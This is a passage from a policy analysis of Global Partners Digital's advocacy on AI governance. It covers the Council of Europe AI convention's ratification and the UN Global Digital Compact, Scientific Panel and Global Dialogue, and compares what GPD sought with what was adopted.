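The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU had ratified on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

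Albania was the latest country to sign, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in June. Five of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the five has ratified it. American ratification looks unlikely for now, given that the current administration left the Freedom Online Coalition this year.

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to them. The EU will too, but through its AI Act, and only for systems that companies sell, supply or use in the EU. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be. The other 18, including the UK, where GPD is based, can wait until they ratify to declare their approach. GPD said in 2024 that campaigners should press governments to choose direct application, which most signatories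 can still do.

In November 2024, CAI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors study the context, consult the people whom a system may affect, judge the risks and plan how to reduce them. These steps are similar to those in GPD's 2026 method for digital public infrastructure. States do not have to use HUDERIA, and GPD warned before its adoption that a non-binding method could leave them with inconsistent standards.

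It is unclear whether GPD still takes part in this work. CAI held its 14th plenary in November 2025, and the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) includes a representative of the Conference of INGOs, one of GPD's regular co-signatories. A new steering committee, CDNET, first met in April 2026. In 2024, GPD said that civil society needed to stay involved despite the time and money this takes. GPD has since lost half of its policy, legal and advocacy staff.

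## What has GPD sought from the United Nations on AI, and with what result?

GPD reached a much wider audience at the United Nations than in Strasbourg, but none of the UN texts it worked on is binding. The main one is the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024. It led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. Human rights have a place in the Compact and the Dialogue, as GPD wanted. GPD also wanted a list of AI uses that governments should ban, but there is none in the Compact or in the points of agreement at the first Dialogue.

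### The Global Digital Compact

GPD's first requests were broad. Its *Global Digital Compact* (2023), a reply to a UN consultation, applied GPD's usual human-rights-based approach to AI and added that people should be able to seek redress as a group and that regulators should have enforcement powers. GPD also wanted governments to prohibit systems whose risks they could not reduce enough, but did not yet specify which ones.

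In April 2024 the UN published a "zero draft" of the Global Digital Compact, the first full text for governments to negotiate, and GPD's proposals became more specific. The General Assembly had just adopted Resolution 78/265, which said that states should not use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. GPD's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) proposed that the Compact name some of these systems: those that use biometrics to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions, and those used for social scoring. This was a sensible tactic because governments had already accepted the general rule, though a list would make it harder for them to accept it without admitting that some of their own systems break it.

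GPD was wary of the new institutions in the draft. It asked the UN to study how any new body would affect human rights before creating it, and not to pre-empt the AI Advisory Body, a group of experts who were still preparing recommendations for the Secretary-General. Its advice on how the bodies should work came from *AI Global Governance*, a 2024 research paper by GPD and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). GPD and ECNL thought that others who proposed modelling AI bodies on existing institutions had neglected how well those models would protect human rights.

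The model for the Scientific Panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports inform policy without prescribing it. GPD wanted to copy that approach but not the IPCC's reliance on consensus, which can create pressure to tone down politically awkward findings. It asked that the AI panel state disagreements openly and report yearly rather than every six months. GPD also objected to the Dialogue combining a discussion forum with the setting of norms. It thought a proposed advisory service at OHCHR, the UN human rights office, would be better at coordinating norms.

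| What GPD wanted | The adopted Compact | Did GPD get it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance based on human rights law | Governments promise to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies | Yes, in principle |
| Transparency, accountability and oversight, with enforcement powers for regulators | Para. 55: governments will promote transparency, accountability and human oversight | Partly |
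| Legal duties for companies where appropriate | A call for companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles | Mostly no |
| A list of prohibited AI uses | No list | No |
| An OHCHR advisory service | Para. 24: recognises the service | Yes, but with a narrower role |

In paragraph 55, which contains the Compact's main commitments on AI, governments promised to assess where AI is heading, make their approaches to governing it compatible, and help developing countries build capacity. They also promised to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight in compliance with international law, which includes human rights law, so GPD can cite the paragraph in its campaigns. But "promote" is a weak commitment, and people harmed by AI systems get no new way to complain.

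The table slightly overstates GPD's influence. The zero draft already treated human rights as a principle for the whole Compact, and the UN had already proposed the advisory service, so GPD was endorsing these ideas rather than introducing them. Its list of prohibited uses was new, but governments left it out.

### Designing the Panel and the Dialogue

The Compact left the details of both bodies to a separate negotiation in 2025. GPD's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) describes how the text changed. GPD liked the first revision, which proposed an Independent Appointment Committee to help oversee the choice of Panel members and opened the whole Dialogue to stakeholders. The second revision gave states more control over appointments and cut stakeholder participation to a single plenary segment. It also limited both bodies to non-military AI, which GPD feared would exclude many dual-use systems.

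With one round of informal talks left, GPD made three requests, about appointments to the Panel, participation in the Dialogue and links to the UN's human rights mechanisms. These mechanisms include OHCHR, the Universal Periodic Review (in which governments examine one another's human rights records) and the "special procedures" (independent experts who report on particular countries or themes). The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

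| Issue | What GPD wanted | What the UN set up | Did GPD get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel appointments | A broader role for stakeholders | An open call for candidates; the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them | Mostly no |
| The Dialogue | Participation by all relevant stakeholders, and no outcome negotiated only by states | Stakeholders take part; the co-chairs write a summary that nobody negotiates | Mostly yes |
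| Human rights mechanisms | Stronger links | Human rights is one of seven themes, but OHCHR is not in the joint secretariat | Partly |
| Military AI | No gap for dual-use systems | Military AI is outside the mandate | No |

*New places for AI Governance at the UN* (2025), a blog analysis, describes the military exclusion as a political compromise to avoid blocking the whole project. It also warns that both bodies will depend largely on voluntary funding, which could threaten the Panel's independence however the UN chooses its members.

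GPD had the most success with the Dialogue, which gives stakeholders a much bigger role than a single plenary segment. Each themed discussion has one co-chair from a government and one from outside government. At the 2026 session on human rights, the co-chairs were Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, and Linda Bonyo, the founder of the African legal organisation Lawyers Hub.

The summary is a mixed success for GPD. GPD did not want states alone to negotiate the outcome, and they do not. But GPD concedes in *UN AI Governance*, its guide for campaigners, that the summary's lack of negotiation "reduces its political weight". A government can easily ignore a text it never agreed to. GPD also rates the process only "partly open" to civil society.

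Some of GPD's earlier advice on the Panel also matches the result. The Panel synthesises existing research in a yearly assessment, with thematic briefs as needed, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI Now Comes the Hard Part*. But scientists had called for an IPCC-like body in *Nature* in May 2023, before GPD and ECNL published their study. On participation, GPD had an ally in the EU, which carries far more weight in a UN negotiation. The EU prioritised the Panel's independence and a multistakeholder Dialogue, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*.

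### The argument with the G77

The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had different objections to the 2025 draft. According to GPD, they said in June that they could not support it. They wanted states to have primacy in global AI governance and the new institutions to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

There is a good case for this position. Tech Policy Press points out that most of these countries had no seat in the G7, the OECD or the other groups where AI governance began. Stakeholder seats often go to organisations that can afford to fill them, such as technology companies and campaigners from rich countries. A minister from a small country could reasonably ask why a London company should have a say in who sits on the Panel. Whatever agreements it has signed, a government without trained regulators will also struggle to protect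 anyone from a harmful AI system.

But governments are also among the worst misusers of AI. If only governments take part, people under surveillance are represented only by the state watching them.

The sharpest disagreement is about what should come first. In 2024 GPD told the UN that risk monitoring and human rights standards "must precede" a global fund for access to AI. It worried that technology transferred for development would be used for other purposes. Under this approach, countries with little computing power would have to wait for help until diplomats agreed on standards, which can take years. GPD did want support for local laws and institutions alongside the technology, so it partly agrees with the G77 on what capacity building should include. A better rule might be to fund low-risk uses, such as crop forecasting, straight away and require human rights assessments for riskier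 ones. That would also fit GPD's principle that obligations should increase with risk.

Some in the Global South do not want faster access to AI. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, criticised the UN's assumption that more access is inherently desirable. They argued that this assumption hides the question of who profits from a "brittle and risky technology". Like GPD, they want enforceable red lines.

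Two networks with a strong interest in development, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, also found common ground with GPD's allies. They were among five coalitions that wrote Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) on the first Dialogue. The coalitions asked for mandatory environmental and human rights assessments across the AI supply chain, rights for communities over their data, and a fair distribution of the value that AI creates. GPD had mentioned market dominance and environmental impact only briefly in 2024. The coalitions also asked governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one", and so combined two sets of priorities that governments have found harder to fit into one document.

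### The first Global Dialogue

GPD prepared for the Dialogue partly through the Global Digital Rights Coalition, whose 25 members include Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Canales's former organisation, Derechos Digitales. GPD hosts a web page for the coalition, which formed for a UN review of internet governance and began working on AI in early 2026.

In its submission that May, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for human rights and gender equality to be a standing agenda item. It wanted people from outside government to get at least half of the speaking time, and a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs. It also wanted the Dialogue to recommend red lines and to set standards for the moratoriums on high-risk AI that OHCHR had called for.

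This was a change for GPD, which in 2024 had wanted to keep the Dialogue separate from norm-setting. It may have decided that the only AI forum open to every government was too useful to limit to discussion. Just before the meeting, GPD asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcomes and to continue the work between sessions.

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 from nearly 170. Aneja and Gupta noted that the United States was absent.

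One of the four themed clusters covered human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight. In that cluster, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that human rights law "constitutes a binding legal framework", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He wanted human oversight to mean that an identified person has the time, competence and power to change or stop a system. He also raised mass surveillance and military AI, which Aneja and Gupta found largely missing from the Dialogue as a whole. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI but not domestic surveillance.

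Governments were divided. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of the G77 and China, Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay belongs to the G77 and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty, so the split is not simply between rich and poor countries. Leaving human rights out of a short statement is weaker evidence of opposition than voting against them.

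Secretary-General António Guterres did name red lines as one of his four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The Global Digital Rights Coalition also ran a session on red lines in Geneva with the Global Digital Justice Forum and OHCHR, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

At the end of July, the five coalitions asked the co-chairs to name examples in their summary. The coalitions' list, like GPD's, included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative design. It left out predictive policing and added AI that enables lethal force or significantly increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

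The additions matter because the Global Digital Rights Coalition had complained in May about a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and preferred discussing present harms to "hypothetical future risks". The Scientific Panel had acknowledged in its preliminary report, presented at the Dialogue, that AI capabilities were improving faster than methods for managing their risks. The coalitions' new list includes some of those risks but still has no entry for systems that evade their developers' control.

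The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract from the UN's digital technology office (ODET). One was that human rights, particularly the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". The others were AI's promise for development, gaps in countries' capacity, and the need for international cooperation. Red lines were not among the four. The coalitions had already called the discussion of human rights "uneven" across the themes and said that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly.

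GPD will have two more chances to influence the UN on AI in 2027. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May, and governments will also review the Compact. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warned that a little-noticed procedural decision on the scope of that review could settle much of the UN's future role in technology. In *Finding a North Star for UN AI Governance*, an October 2026 essay for GPD, Canales argued that AI's effect on human rights should be "a matter of choice" rather than chance, and asked who gets to choose.

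### Working from inside a delegation

GPD has also tried to influence UN decisions through long-running work on internet governance. In 2025 it tracked governments' positions in WSIS+20, the UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which dealt with digital development and internet governance. It also published a joint call with ten steps for involving stakeholders in the negotiations. When governments adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December, Kaspar welcomed it in GPD's statement (2025) to the high-level meeting.

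In 2026, Canales took a supporting role on the UK delegation to the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, scheduled for 9 to 27 November in Doha. The conference plans the agency's next four years of work. The ITU also helps run the secretariat of the Global Dialogue, so its priorities matter for AI. Canales's co-author on GPD's guide to the conference was a member of the US delegation.

Only governments can vote at ITU conferences, and civil society groups that aren't on a government delegation have to pay to become members, according to GPD's *International Telecommunication Union*. A place on a delegation lets an advocate suggest wording before governments agree on a text. For an organisation as small as GPD, working with one receptive official may achieve more than making many public submissions.

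Joining a government delegation means giving up some freedom to disagree. A delegation represents its government, so a member who publicly attacks the government's position is unlikely to stay on it for long. The British government has also funded GPD, and GPD still needs to press it to apply the Council of Europe's treaty fully to companies. The guide discloses both delegation roles, which helps readers judge its advice, but outsiders cannot see what an adviser argued for in private or chose not to say. GPD notes that joining a delegation "requires political support", and campaigners whose governments see them as opponents are unlikely to get it.
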